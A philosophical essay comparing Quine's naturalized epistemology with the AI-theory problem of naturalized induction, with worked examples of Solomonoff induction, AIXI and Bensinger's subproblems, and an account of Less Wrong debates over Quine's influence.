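# What naturalized induction for AI agents takes from Quine's naturalized epistemology

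## Two projects called "naturalized"

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people acquire it, and what entitles them to it. In 1969 the American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed that epistemologists treat human knowledge as a natural phenomenon and study it with the help of science. Philosophers call this proposal naturalized epistemology, after the title of his essay. Naturalized induction is an open problem in the theory of AI. Rob Bensinger named it in the winter of 2013–14 while writing up ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The problem is to specify a reasoner that does this well and whose picture of the world includes itself as one physical thing among others.

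The two projects are alike in more than name. Each concerns a physical system that takes in signals and puts out a theory of the world, and each is opposed to Descartes. It is much less obvious what the later project takes from the earlier one. They may be a single programme, applied first to people and then to machines, or they may share a word and little else. Naturalized induction may also bring back, in mathematical form, what Quine wanted philosophers to give up.

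### Quine's essay

In 1641, René Descartes set out to rebuild science from its foundations by withholding assent from anything he could doubt. Few philosophers now share his demand for certainty, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* lists other parts of his approach that many of them have kept. They work by reflection rather than experiment, and they treat epistemology as independent of the sciences, even prior to them. They ask how people ought to form beliefs as well as how they do, and they feel obliged to answer the sceptic who doubts that anyone knows anything.

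Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, approaches this tradition through mathematics. He divides work on the foundations of mathematics into a conceptual side, which defines obscure concepts in terms of clearer ones, and a doctrinal side, which proves less obvious laws from more obvious ones. The two sides support each other. Anyone who could define every mathematical concept in logical terms could rewrite every theorem as a statement of logic, and logical truths are either obvious or follow from obvious truths by obvious steps. This reduction did not fully succeed, because mathematics reduces to logic together with set theory, the theory of collections, and the axioms of set theory are less certain than most of the theorems mathematicians derive from them.

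Empiricists, who hold that knowledge of nature comes through the senses, wanted to do something similar for natural science, with sense experience in place of logic. They had to define a body, such as an apple, in sensory terms (the conceptual side) and justify claims about bodies in those terms (the doctrinal side).

David Hume tried both in the eighteenth century. He identified the apple with the impressions people have of it. This made a few statements about apples certain, because they now only reported a present impression. But it did not make "all apples have seeds" or "this apple will still be here tomorrow" any more certain. Quine thinks nobody has got any further with justification since, writing that "The Humean predicament is the human predicament." Even a modest generalization covers more cases than the person asserting it has observed, so observations can never entail it.

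Philosophers made progress with definitions. Jeremy Bentham saw that they could explain a word without finding an object for it to name, by translating every whole sentence in which it occurs. A philosopher could therefore hope to turn sentences about apples into sentences about impressions without claiming that an apple is any particular bundle of impressions. Set theory allowed these translations to use sets of impressions, sets of those sets, and so on. Bertrand Russell proposed to construct the external world from impressions and such sets, and in 1928 Rudolf Carnap came closest to doing so. By then nobody expected the construction to provide certainty. A complete translation would still have been valuable, because it would have made the sensory evidence for science explicit and shown that physical concepts are in principle dispensable, and therefore legitimate.

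Quine argues that no such translation exists, because a sentence about bodies hardly ever implies any experience on its own. Someone who believes "there is a lump of iron in this box" may expect a compass needle to swing when she brings the compass close. That expectation also depends on her beliefs about magnetism, and on her believing that the needle turns freely and that the iron is near enough to affect it. If the needle stays still, at least one of these beliefs is false, but the observation doesn't show which. Predictions follow from a block of theory, and a failed prediction counts against the whole block, a view philosophers call holism. The iron sentence therefore has no list of experiences of its own into which it could be translated.

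With definition and justification both out of reach, Quine asks, "Why not settle for psychology?" The standard objection was that this is circular, since psychology is part of the science that needs justifying. Quine agrees that the objection works against anyone who uses science to validate science, but he has given up that goal and wants to understand the link between observation and theory. For that purpose, it would be odd to ignore what scientists have found out about eyes and brains. He borrows an image from Otto Neurath, who belonged with Carnap to the Vienna Circle, a group of scientifically minded philosophers. In Neurath's image, a mariner has to rebuild his boat while staying afloat in it.

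Epistemology then becomes "a chapter of psychology" that studies a human subject. The subject receives experimentally controlled input, such as patterns of light at various frequencies, and eventually produces a description of a three-dimensional world and its history. Quine calls the input meager and the output torrential. Studying the gap between them is supposed to show how evidence relates to theory, and how far theory goes beyond any available evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* quotes his later question, from 1974, of how anyone could find out about the external world "from such meager traces", and stresses that he meant it as a scientific question with an answer.

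Quine keeps some of the old epistemology. He still holds that whatever evidence there is for science is sensory evidence. He allows formal reconstructions of knowledge to continue where practicable, because an imaginative construction, like a mechanical simulation, can hint at actual psychological processes. He also points out that the investigator is in the same position as her subject, since people constructed psychology and the rest of natural science from stimulations like those she gives the subject in the laboratory. Epistemology is therefore part of natural science, while natural science, as a human construction, is part of what epistemology studies. Quine calls this "reciprocal containment" and does not consider the circularity vicious.

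Most readers have taken the essay to recommend that psychology replace epistemology entirely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, very few naturalist philosophers today endorse that position, though their discussions still usually start with the essay.

### Priors, Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Naturalized induction grew out of work on prediction by machines, where the central notion is the prior. A Bayesian reasoner begins with a set of hypotheses, its hypothesis space, and a starting probability for each, which together form its prior. After each observation, it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the observation well. A possibility outside the hypothesis space can never gain probability.

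A designer cannot avoid the matter by leaving the prior out. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) explains in a note that a machine without a prior fails to work, like a calculator with no fixed rules for arithmetic, rather than defaulting to a sensible neutral setting such as equal odds for heads and tails. Even a designer who disapproves of priors would have to build in something that does the same job.

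In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer could produce. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe the resulting method, Solomonoff induction, as a union of Bayesian reasoning with algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex a piece of data is by the length of the programs that generate it. The recipe is short. Write the observations as a string of 0s and 1s. Choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Give each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ). The prior weight of a string x is then

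M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and the probability that the next bit is 1, after the data x, is M(x1) divided by M(x), where x1 is the string x with a 1 added at the end.

A toy example with invented program lengths shows how this yields predictions. Suppose there were only three programs. A 4-bit program prints 0 forever, a 5-bit program prints 01 over and over, and a 9-bit program prints 01 three times and then 1 forever. Their weights are 1/16, 1/32 and 1/512. The first bit observed is 0, which all three programs print. The second bit then has a 32/49 chance of being 0, or about 65 percent, because the shortest program prints 0 next and the other two print 1. The second bit turns out to be 1, which rules out the 4-bit program. The data continue until they read 010101, and both remaining programs have matched every bit. The 5-bit program prints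 0 next and the 9-bit program prints 1. Since their weights are in a ratio of 16 to 1, the next bit is 0 with probability 16/17, about 94 percent. If it is 1 instead, the 5-bit program is ruled out too, and only the 9-bit program remains.

The real calculation runs over infinitely many programs. Some of them eventually stop printing, so the probabilities for the next bit can add up to slightly less than 1. Solomonoff induction guarantees that if some computable rule generates the data, and the shortest program for that rule is 1,000 bits long, then about 1,000 bits of evidence in the rule's favour are enough to rank it first, however strange the rule. Nobody can run the procedure, because no algorithm can determine in general which programs will ever print a given string, so it serves as a standard against which to compare practical methods.

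Solomonoff induction only predicts. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) combined it with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions under uncertainty, and called the result AIXI. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Each hypothesis is now a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. After every cycle, AIXI discards the programs whose output didn't match the percepts it received. It then calculates the total reward to expect from each available action up to some horizon, weighting each possible course of events by the surviving programs and assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step. It takes the action with the highest total. Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and says its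 major drawback is that it is uncomputable.

For example, suppose actions and rewards are single bits, and there are two equally weighted candidate environments. One returns each action as the reward, and the other returns the opposite bit. AIXI outputs 1 and receives a reward of 1. This rules out the second environment, so AIXI outputs 1 from then on.

Neither environment contains anything that corresponds to AIXI. The programs describe what AIXI interacts with, and none of them includes AIXI's own computation. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the original AIXI, which Hutter invented, "a Cartesian dualist". It mentions the common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating him. AI theorists use "Cartesian" for any model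 in which agent and environment are separate and affect each other only through fixed channels. The word alludes to Descartes' doctrine that mind and body are distinct things that act on each other, not to his quest for certainty, which Quine was attacking.

### The problem Bensinger named

Yudkowsky set out his thoughts on the problem on Facebook and answered questions there for several hours. Bensinger then worked out how to present the material as a series of posts, and several people, including Yudkowsky, commented on the drafts. The aim was to write up open problems using as little of Yudkowsky's time as possible. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, the opening post, traces the problem to algorithmic information theory and formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies belief using the mathematics of logic and probability.

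In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger (2014) defines the task as building an algorithm that makes accurate generalizations and predictions from data, and that regards itself, its data and its hypotheses as "reducible to its physical posits". Posits are the things a theory takes to exist. A reasoner that posits atoms must therefore be able to treat its own memory, its camera readings and the hypotheses it is weighing as arrangements of atoms. In an exchange with readers, Bensinger described naturalized induction more briefly as the problem of defining an AI's priors, given that the AI is a physical process not fundamentally different from any other.

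In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues that Solomonoff induction fails as a foundation for AI because it is Cartesian, and that unlimited computing power would not fix this. A machine that approximated AIXI would be a physical object, so its surroundings could heat it, damage it or rewrite its memory without sending anything through its input channel, and its hypotheses cannot represent such events.

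Bensinger lists five subproblems:

1. Solomonoff bug-spotting. Find and formalize the ways in which approximations to AIXI go wrong. The stock example is the anvil problem, the worry that such an agent might drop an anvil on its own hardware because none of its hypotheses treats the blow as the end of its experience.
2. Hypothesis idiom selection. Decide what sort of mathematical object a hypothesis should be. Solomonoff used programs; the candidates also include automata, which are simple rule-following machines, and the structures that logicians call models.
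3. Expressivity. Decide how wide a range of worlds the reasoner should be able to consider, given that humans are themselves unsure about exotic physics. Bensinger's examples are time travel, hypercomputation (physical processes that compute what no ordinary computer can) and unusual mathematical structures.
4. First-person reductionism. Find reasonable priors for bridge hypotheses, the uncertain and revisable beliefs that link a reasoner's data to states of the physical world.
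5. Anthropics. Work out how a reasoner should take account of the fact that it exists, for example when several copies of it exist and it cannot tell which one it is.

He presents this as one angle on two larger problems: what form an AI's hypotheses should take and what probabilities it should give them before it has any data. Other researchers approach these problems through the amount of computation required, uncertainty about logic and mathematics, or the stability of an agent's beliefs as it modifies itself. Bensinger focuses on giving the AI a realistic conception of nature and of its place in it.

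### Where they differ

Quine asks how people get from the stimulation of their senses to a theory of the world. Bensinger and Yudkowsky want a formal prior over worlds that contain the reasoner. The people Quine studies already have starting assumptions, which psychologists can try to discover, but an AI designer has to write down the AI's starting assumptions.

An example from each project makes the contrast clearer. Quine cites Hüseyin Yilmaz, who showed how some structural features of colour perception could have been predicted from their survival value. This is a finding about creatures that exist, and a better experiment on colour vision could overturn it. In AI, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from AIXI and changes what a hypothesis describes. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a joint account of the agent and everything around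 it, and simpler universes get more prior probability. The agent therefore has to predict its own actions along with its percepts. No measurement of human perception could refute this prior. A critic would have to show that it gives no weight to the world the agent is actually in, or that an agent using it learns badly.

So the two projects produce different things and have different standards of success. That weakens the idea of a single programme, but the later project could still owe something to the earlier one, since people often borrow from work that had another purpose. Whether the later project inherits anything here depends on which of four senses of "inherit" is meant.

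Saying that naturalized induction takes something from Quine's naturalized epistemology can mean four things. The first is historical descent, in which the people who started the later project got ideas from the earlier one, directly or through intermediaries. The evidence for descent is biographical, such as citations, teachers, reading and what those people have said. The second is a shared claim, for instance that a mind is a physical process. Two parties can make the same claim without having heard of each other, and they can also use the same sentence to assert different things. The third is a shared question, which the two projects may answer in opposite ways. The fourth is that the earlier project contains a result or method that the later one can use. This is the hardest to establish. Everyone on both sides may agree that minds are physical, for example, without that agreement helping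 anyone specify a prior more precisely.

AIXI inherits from Solomonoff in all of these senses. Hutter took the theory from Solomonoff, agrees that shorter programs deserve more weight, asks how to predict when the source of the data is unknown, and built Solomonoff's prior into AIXI as a working part. Quine inherits from Carnap in only some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Carnap as the main philosophical influence on Quine, so there is descent. Both hold that the evidence for science is sensory, and both ask how that evidence bears on theory. But Quine gave up Carnap's method, the step-by-step definition of physical concepts from experience.

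## The case that they are one programme

More than two years before Bensinger described naturalized induction, readers of Less Wrong, a forum for essays on reasoning, were arguing about how much Yudkowsky's philosophy had in common with Quine's. Yudkowsky published much of his work on the forum, and Bensinger later posted his there. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, one of the forum's writers on philosophy, told the others that they belonged to a movement he called Quinean naturalism, which went back to Quine's work in the 1960s. If he was right, naturalized epistemology and naturalized induction look like two stages of one programme.

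### Muehlhauser's argument

Muehlhauser wanted the forum to stop ignoring academic philosophy. Yudkowsky had written that he had never heard of a central collection of the kind of reductionist, naturalistic philosophy of mind he was looking for. Muehlhauser replied that hundreds of philosophers did this work, including Hilary Kornblith, Stephen Stich and the Churchlands.

Muehlhauser's main evidence was a list of positions that Quine held and that Muehlhauser considered standard on Less Wrong. Quine thought that good philosophy is continuous with science and that philosophers have no special insight of their own to contribute. He rejected a priori knowledge, which is knowledge that does not depend on experience, and libertarian free will, the idea that people make choices that earlier causes do not determine. When faced with a traditional big question, he preferred to show that it rested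 on a confusion or to replace it with a question that somebody could answer.

*On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism* (Hubálek 2025) describes the same outlook in Quine. Philosophers may go on doing most of what they have always done, but they lose their old role of supplying science with its foundations. A naturalistic philosopher begins with the theory of the world she has inherited. She tentatively believes all of it but expects some parts to be wrong, without knowing which.

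Muehlhauser quoted the preface to *Rethinking Intuition* to show what the two camps oppose. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus's definition of justice requires people to return whatever they have borrowed. Socrates refutes the definition by objecting that it would be unjust to return weapons to a man who has gone mad. He gives no argument for this judgement, which most people would share, and many philosophers still test their definitions against judgements like it. Psychologists have since found that most everyday concepts don't have strict definitions, and that people still find some fallacies plausible after thinking them over. A Quinean naturalist concludes that philosophers should find out what produces these judgements before relying on them.

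Quine and Yudkowsky are most alike in how they treat circularity. Quine let epistemologists use science to study how people arrive at science. Yudkowsky held that anyone who wonders how far to trust her own mind has to use that mind to find out. Muehlhauser took these to be the same answer to the same worry, and described Yudkowsky's version as an "eerily echo-ish" defence of Quine's.

He then conceded that Less Wrong had got many things right "without much interaction with Quinean naturalism". He had also written that Less Wrong's philosophy had its roots in Quinean naturalism. Both statements can be true only if Quinean naturalism influenced Less Wrong indirectly.

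In the discussion, Yudkowsky said that he had invented his views on ethics himself, when his work on AI required them, and had only afterwards looked for the nearest equivalents in philosophy. But he acknowledged debts to the logician Alfred Tarski on truth, Alfred Korzybski on language, the pragmatist Charles Peirce, and Judea Pearl, who works on causality and AI. Muehlhauser took Yudkowsky's word that he had come up with most of his philosophy on his own.

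One commenter still argued for Quine's influence. People rarely remember where they picked up an idea, he said, and Quine influenced many people who influenced many others. He added that there were no Quinean naturalists before Quine and plenty after him. Muehlhauser suggested a possible link through Daniel Dennett, a widely read philosopher who had moved to Harvard to study with Quine. But another reader said he had reached many of the same conclusions as Yudkowsky, some of them in primary school, and had not heard of Quine until his early twenties. His sources were science fiction, popular science and the memoirs of the physicist Richard Feynman. The argument from timing is also weak, because Muehlhauser traced parts of the outlook to Hume, Peirce and John Dewey, who all came before Quine.

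So the later project did not descend directly from Quine, and indirect descent is possible but unproved. The concession doesn't affect the shared claims, since two people can agree without ever having been in contact. Nor does it affect the shared question, at least in the form of how a mind can examine and correct itself. It is mild evidence against Quine having results that the later project could use, because if Less Wrong got this far without him, it had not needed anything he found. Muehlhauser seems to have thought much the same, since he advised most people to learn statistics, AI and cognitive science rather than read Quine.

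### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky did not deny that he and the Quineans agreed about a great deal, but he said the agreement was unimportant. He had concluded at about fourteen that there is no libertarian free will, and he thought the interesting work that remained was explaining why human brains find the question so puzzling.

He proposed free will as a test. In his view, somebody who says that free will is nonsense has hardly started. He wanted an answer that describes particular algorithms the brain runs without its owner's awareness, and shows how they produce both the feeling of free choice and the apparent paradoxes about it. He asked Muehlhauser for a single philosophical question that Quineans had turned into a cognitive algorithm in this way. Agreeing that such work is a good idea did not count, just as agreeing that evolution is true does not count as doing evolutionary biology.

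He also had practical reasons. He thought Quinean philosophers use much the same skills in their daily work as other philosophers, and that he could not hire them to work out what algorithm a brain is running without retraining them extensively. He called philosophy a sick field, devoted to arguing and admiring problems instead of solving them, and thought novices would do better to study settled physics or mainstream AI. He also judged his essays by how far they helped build a safe AI or cleared up a confusion for good, whereas Muehlhauser seemed to sort them by the positions they implied in famous debates.

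Yudkowsky's most relevant remark was about naturalized epistemology, which Muehlhauser had included in a list of more than twenty useful contributions from philosophers. Yudkowsky allowed that calling epistemology a branch of cognitive science might be an exciting position within philosophy, but said it did not change what he expected about how people think, or "tell me how to build an AI". This is an objection to the idea that Quine left something an AI theorist could use, and it applies even if every item on Muehlhauser's list of agreements is correct.

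Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky's standard was too high, since most of Yudkowsky's own essays did not reduce a philosophical question to an algorithm either, and Yudkowsky presumably thought them useful. Quineans also study how to do philosophy despite one's biases, a major theme in Yudkowsky's writing. Muehlhauser cited Eric Schwitzgebel's work on how introspection works and why it confuses philosophers. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky already drew on philosophers such as Nick Bostrom.

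Bostrom is a good example, because the discussion mentioned his work on anthropic reasoning, and anthropics later became one of Bensinger's five subproblems. His work shows that philosophers can produce something useful to naturalized induction, but it doesn't show that Quine did.

Another difficulty with arguing from membership in a movement is that its members disagree about Quine. Stich is on Muehlhauser's list of Quineans, but he rejects the project he attributes to Quine. In *Naturalizing Epistemology* (1993), he distinguishes three projects that might go by that name and argues that Quine's is incoherent, because nobody could get what they want from an epistemological theory by pursuing it. One commenter rejected the Quinean label for Less Wrong and called its outlook "logical empiricism with a computational twist", which would put it nearer to Carnap.

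### Whether Quine only describes

Another commenter thought Quine had missed most of the point of epistemology. As he saw it, people on Less Wrong first work out how a perfectly rational being, such as an ideal AI, would learn, and then how humans learn. They use the comparison to make humans reason more like the ideal. He thought Quine only wanted to know how humans learn. He added that a Bayesian account should replace Quine's image of rebuilding a boat at sea.

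Muehlhauser replied that Quine did most of his important work before 1970, without modern probability theory or AI, and was wrong about many things, including behaviourism. But Quine and Yudkowsky both believed that people have to use their minds to find out how they gain knowledge, and to correct the mistakes they discover as they go. Muehlhauser thought this belief was enough to count as naturalized epistemology. Later researchers, including Pearl and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, had improved naturalized epistemology, and Yudkowsky had learned from them.

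This answers only part of the complaint. If Quine wanted people to correct their mistakes, he was doing more than describing how they think. But Muehlhauser offered no counterpart to the ideal reasoner, which is what the problem of naturalized induction is about.

The commenter's impression is understandable, because in the 1969 essay Quine proposed to settle for psychology, and psychologists mostly report what people do. Jaegwon Kim's well-known objection is that this leaves out justification. Quine answered such critics in 1986, in a reply to the philosopher Morton White that *Epistemology as Engineering?* (Wrenn 2006) quotes at length. He wrote that naturalized epistemologists still work with norms, because normative epistemology is "a branch of engineering". He called it a technology for seeking truth or, more cautiously, for making predictions.

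Engineers designing a bridge take its purpose as given and use physics, geology and economics to work out which designs serve that purpose. Someone who wants true beliefs can proceed the same way. Mathematics helps her estimate probable error and avoid the gambler's fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a run of heads makes tails more likely. She can learn about perceptual illusions and wishful thinking from psychologists, and physics and neurology give her reasons to discount reports of the occult.

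Quine adds that a norm of this kind "becomes descriptive when the terminal parameter is expressed". The terminal parameter is the goal. Once it is stated, the advice "You ought to ignore soothsayers" becomes "People who want true beliefs about the future will do worse if they rely on soothsayers", a factual claim that scientists can check. In his late book *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine's chief example of such a norm is the old empiricist principle that there is nothing in the mind that was not first in the senses. Scientists have found that information about the world reaches people only through their sensory receptors. This is a fallible finding, but it also serves as advice not to rely on telepaths.

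Wrenn has a better example, from neuroscience, in which an experiment directly yields advice about how to investigate. Researchers use fMRI scans to find out which areas of the brain are active during a task. The scans track blood flow, but neurons process information with electrical signals, so for years it was unclear how far to trust the results. In 2001 Logothetis and colleagues published simultaneous measurements of both. Blood flow in an area correlated with the input it received and the processing inside it, but not with the signals it sent out. So researchers have good reason to use fMRI to look for areas that receive or process information, but should not use it to look for areas that produce output.

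Wrenn distinguishes seven versions of the complaint that a scientific epistemology cannot be normative, and thinks Quine's reply defeats only the four least sophisticated. Quine shows that scientists can recommend methods relative to a goal, but not that the goal is worth having or that epistemologists don't need norms that hold whatever a person's goals are.

These gaps matter to philosophers, but an AI designer can tolerate them because Bensinger starts with a goal, which is to find an algorithm that makes accurate generalizations and predictions. That goal resembles Quine's. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine calls normative epistemology "the technology of anticipating sensory stimulation", which nearly describes Solomonoff induction. This is the best evidence that their aims are similar, but the match is awkward. Bensinger wants to replace Solomonoff induction, and it would be hard to say what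 was wrong with it if anticipating input were the whole goal.

Johnsen argues in *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"* that Quine's 1969 essay gives up only rational reconstruction. On his reading, Quine misled nearly everyone by using "epistemology" for that one enterprise, so that abandoning it sounded like abandoning the whole subject. This would answer critics who might suspect that Quine added the engineering later to repair a position that had originally left norms out.

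According to Johnsen, Quine wants psychologists to identify the norms that people already follow when they form theories. One of these is simplicity. Someone who sees a grey cat in the garden on Monday and again on Tuesday has to decide, usually without noticing, whether she has seen one cat or two. She tends to choose whichever answer involves fewer objects, less sudden change and fewer irregularities in nature. Scientists do this deliberately. They also prefer theories that are general, that observations could refute, and that disturb as few of their existing beliefs as possible. People weigh these virtues differently, so they can reach conflicting theories from similar evidence.

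The fact that people follow a norm does not normally show that they ought to follow it. Johnsen thinks Quine can make this inference because nobody has an independent way of identifying the true theories, so nobody can check whether another method would find more of them. People have to treat their best account of how they arrive at theories as their account of how they ought to, although they can revise any part of it.

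This argument is much weaker for machines. A designer choosing between two learning algorithms can run both on data whose source she knows and see which learns faster. She still relies on her own science to do this, but she doesn't have to rely on either machine's reasoning. She can therefore rank them without assuming that the norms a machine happens to follow are the ones it should follow.

Carlson, in *Traditional Epistemology and Epistemology Naturalized*, agrees that Quine always meant to improve people's beliefs, but thinks much of the improvement comes from clarifying concepts. Quine often clarified concepts without using psychology. For example, he reduced arithmetic to set theory, even though sets are less clear than numbers, because the reduction shows connections between concepts that people might otherwise miss. Since Quine regarded scientific theory as a tool for prediction,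 Carlson counts this work as engineering too. Gary Ebbs, another interpreter of Quine, finds the norms in how people construct theories, and treats Quine's account of how people link their sentences to sensory stimulation as purely descriptive. Carlson concedes that the disagreement with Ebbs may be only one of terminology.

The dates support Johnsen and Carlson. Quine already wrote in *Word and Object*, nine years before the essay, that a philosopher can "scrutinize and improve the system from within". The charge that he only describes is therefore wrong about his later work and probably wrong about the essay too.

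### Advice and specification

Quine's norms are for people who already have beliefs and ways of changing them, whereas Bensinger wants to specify a reasoner that does not exist yet. The one-programme view needs some way of getting from norms for existing reasoners to a specification for a new one.

Quine's own wording offers some support for treating the two as one programme. In *Science and Sensibilia*, Quine (1980) opened a series of lectures by asking how we can "fabricate our elaborate theory" of other minds and the external world from the occasional triggering of our sensory receptors. A full answer would describe a procedure that engineers might be able to build a machine to carry out. In a late essay that Carlson quotes, Quine says the naturalistic epistemologist studies how people's theory of the physical world is in fact projected from their neural intake, "or might be, or should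 be", which goes well beyond reporting what humans do. On the AI side, Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014) is subtitled "Reductionism as Engineering Problem".

But Quine's actual advice falls far short of a procedure. Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo watch a coin land heads five times in a row. Before the first toss, Ada was certain that the coin was fair, Ben thought there was one chance in a thousand that it had two heads, and Cleo thought there was one chance in two. All three avoid the gambler's fallacy and update correctly. A two-headed coin is sure to land heads five times, while a fair coin does so one time in 32, so Cleo now thinks the odds are 32 to 1 that the coin has two heads. She expects another head with probability 65/66, or about 98 percent. Ben's probability is about 52 percent, and Ada's is still 50 percent.

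Quine's warning about the gambler's fallacy is compatible with all three answers. People can usually choose among them from what they know about coins and conjurors. If they know too little, they can look up how common two-headed coins are, which would also be engineering in Quine's sense. But a machine that is supposed to learn such things for itself needs a prior before it can look anything up.

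Simplicity is more promising, because Solomonoff's prior also favours simple hypotheses. Quine admitted that standards of simplicity were still difficult to formulate, though Solomonoff had supplied a formula five years before Quine's essay. The preference for theories that disturb few existing beliefs is even less help at the start, since a reasoner that has received no data has no theory of the world to preserve.

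A defender of the one-programme view could reply that the advice is meant for the designer, a human inquirer who can use the science she has inherited to build a better reasoner, just as Quine recommends. This is true, and it places naturalized induction within the broad enterprise that Quine described, but it also places bridge-building there, along with every other use of science to reach a goal. The designer also still needs a prior to give the machine.

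Quine's epistemology and naturalized induction differ most on the problem that gave naturalized induction its name. Quine never had to tell anyone who takes his advice that she has a body, or that a heavy enough blow to the head would end her observations, because she already knows. Bensinger's problem is how to specify a reasoner that could come to believe this about itself.

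## The case that only the word is shared

Bensinger left no record of taking the word "naturalized" from Quine, though readers who know the phrase "naturalized epistemology" will suspect that he did. There is also a philosophical reason to doubt it, because Quine and Bensinger both write against Descartes but object to different beliefs of his.

### What the founding texts cite

Bensinger (2014) created the wiki page on naturalized induction on 26 January 2014. There he associates the term with naturalism, as opposed to "Cartesian" reasoners. He does not mention Quine on that page or in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, *Bridge Collapse*, *Solomonoff Cartesianism* or *The Problem with AIXI*. In *Bridge Collapse* he presents "naturalized induction" as his own name for the project.

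Bensinger does cite other philosophers. *Bridge Collapse* quotes Descartes' *Meditations* and includes a note on David Chalmers, who argues that physical facts do not explain consciousness. In two of the posts, Bensinger refers to Daniel Dennett, whom Muehlhauser had suggested as a link between Quine and Less Wrong. He mentions in one that Dennett has discussed an old story-writing program, and in the other he borrows Dennett's definition of a technical term. Neither reference concerns Quine's epistemology.

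Quine's name appears in the readers' comments under *The Problem with AIXI*, but as an ordinary word. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine, and some readers proposed agents that would contain a "quined" description of themselves. The term honours Quine because, in his work on logical paradoxes, he devised a sentence that refers to itself without using a word like "this". Logicians had used the underlying technique since Kurt Gödel's work in 1931.

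Later researchers could state the problem without the word "naturalized". In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), Soares described an agent that must use sensory data to infer a universe that "embeds (and computes) the agent". He compared this with problems that Solomonoff and Hutter had formalized. Bensinger lists the report as additional reading for his posts. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the obstacles facing such agents, introduces them as "embedded" in their environment.

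Bensinger may still have had Quine's phrase in mind. Philosophers had been talking for decades about naturalizing one subject or another. Muehlhauser, who had told the forum two years earlier that it belonged to a Quinean movement, also joined a Facebook discussion of the first post. But in that discussion he asked for the problem to be stated in the notation of an existing AI paper. None of these texts shows where Bensinger got the word. Even if he did borrow it from Quine, he could have done so without taking any of the theory that went with it.

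### Two meanings of "Cartesian"

Quine uses the adjective "Cartesian" once in his essay, to describe the quest for certainty. Bensinger uses it to describe models that separate the reasoner from the physical world. He deliberately leaves immortality out of the definition, although Descartes also thought that the mind could exist without the body. An agent could have a Cartesian barrier between its thoughts and the world and still expect its experiences to end.

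He illustrates this with two abstract computers called Alice and Everett. Alice is the agent, and Everett stands for everything else that affects how well Alice does. They take turns writing a 0 or a 1, and each bit one writes appears on the other's input tape. They cannot affect each other in any other way, so Everett cannot erase Alice's working memory or switch Alice off.

Suppose Alice starts with four equally probable hypotheses: Everett always writes 0, always writes 1, copies Alice's last bit, or reverses it. Alice writes 1 and Everett answers with 1. This rules out "always 0" and "reverses", and leaves the other two at 50 percent each. If Alice keeps writing 1, it will never learn which is true. This design allows Alice to be uncertain about Everett, but Alice has no hypothesis in which Everett damages its memory, and adding more programs of the same kind would not supply one.

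A reasoner can start from data it never questions without seeking certainty in Descartes' sense. Alice takes the bits it has received for granted, but it doesn't try to derive equally secure beliefs about Everett from them. Carnap, too, started from sense data without expecting certainty about the world.

The two Cartesian ideas are therefore independent, and every combination of them is possible:

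| | Seeks certain foundations | Does not seek certain foundations |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoner separate from the world** | Descartes | A Solomonoff inductor |
| **Reasoner part of the physical world** | A physicalist who rests knowledge on infallible reports of her own experience | Quine; a naturalized inductor |

The physicalist in the lower left is the least familiar of these. A physicalist of this kind believes that pain is a brain process, and that a sincere report of pain cannot be mistaken because the process that constitutes the pain also produces the report. She hopes to rebuild science on such reports. She may be wrong about brains, but her view is consistent. Quine also thought that people's reports of their own experience were highly certain, but he did not think them infallible or try to derive science from them.

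Quine and the naturalized inductor are in the same box of the table, which also counts against the view that only the word is shared. Quine rejected dualism as well as the quest for certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that nothing happens in the world, "not the flicker of a thought", without some physical change. Bensinger does not want the AI to be certain how its perceptions arise from the physical world. Its designers are not certain of this, and making the AI's beliefs harder to revise would not give it knowledge that they lack. So the two men share both positions, though each named his project after only one of them.

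When Quine rejects dualism, he is making a claim about people, whereas Bensinger is objecting to the form of AIXI's hypotheses. Hutter could accept everything Quine says about the physical basis of thought and still define AIXI exactly as he did, because AIXI's dualism lies in that form and not in its designer's opinions. A designer who agrees with Quine still has to find a different form for the hypotheses.

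### Whether one idea leads to the other

Descartes would have seen certainty and dualism as connected. He found that he could doubt whether he had a body but not whether he existed, since he had to exist to doubt. In the passage Bensinger quotes, Descartes says that he has a clear idea of himself as a thing that thinks and takes up no space, and a clear idea of body as a thing that takes up space and does not think. He concludes that he is distinct from his body and could exist without it. Dualism might also support certainty. If his thoughts do not depend on any organ, no defect in an organ can interfere with his access to them.

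This explains how one adjective came to cover both ideas, but it does not show that anyone who accepts one must accept the other. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of Quine on belief shows why the argument from doubt fails. If Mary is the Dean but Tom does not know this, he can believe that the Dean sings well without believing that Mary does. In the same way, someone could be certain that her mind exists and doubt that her brain does, even if her mind is her brain.

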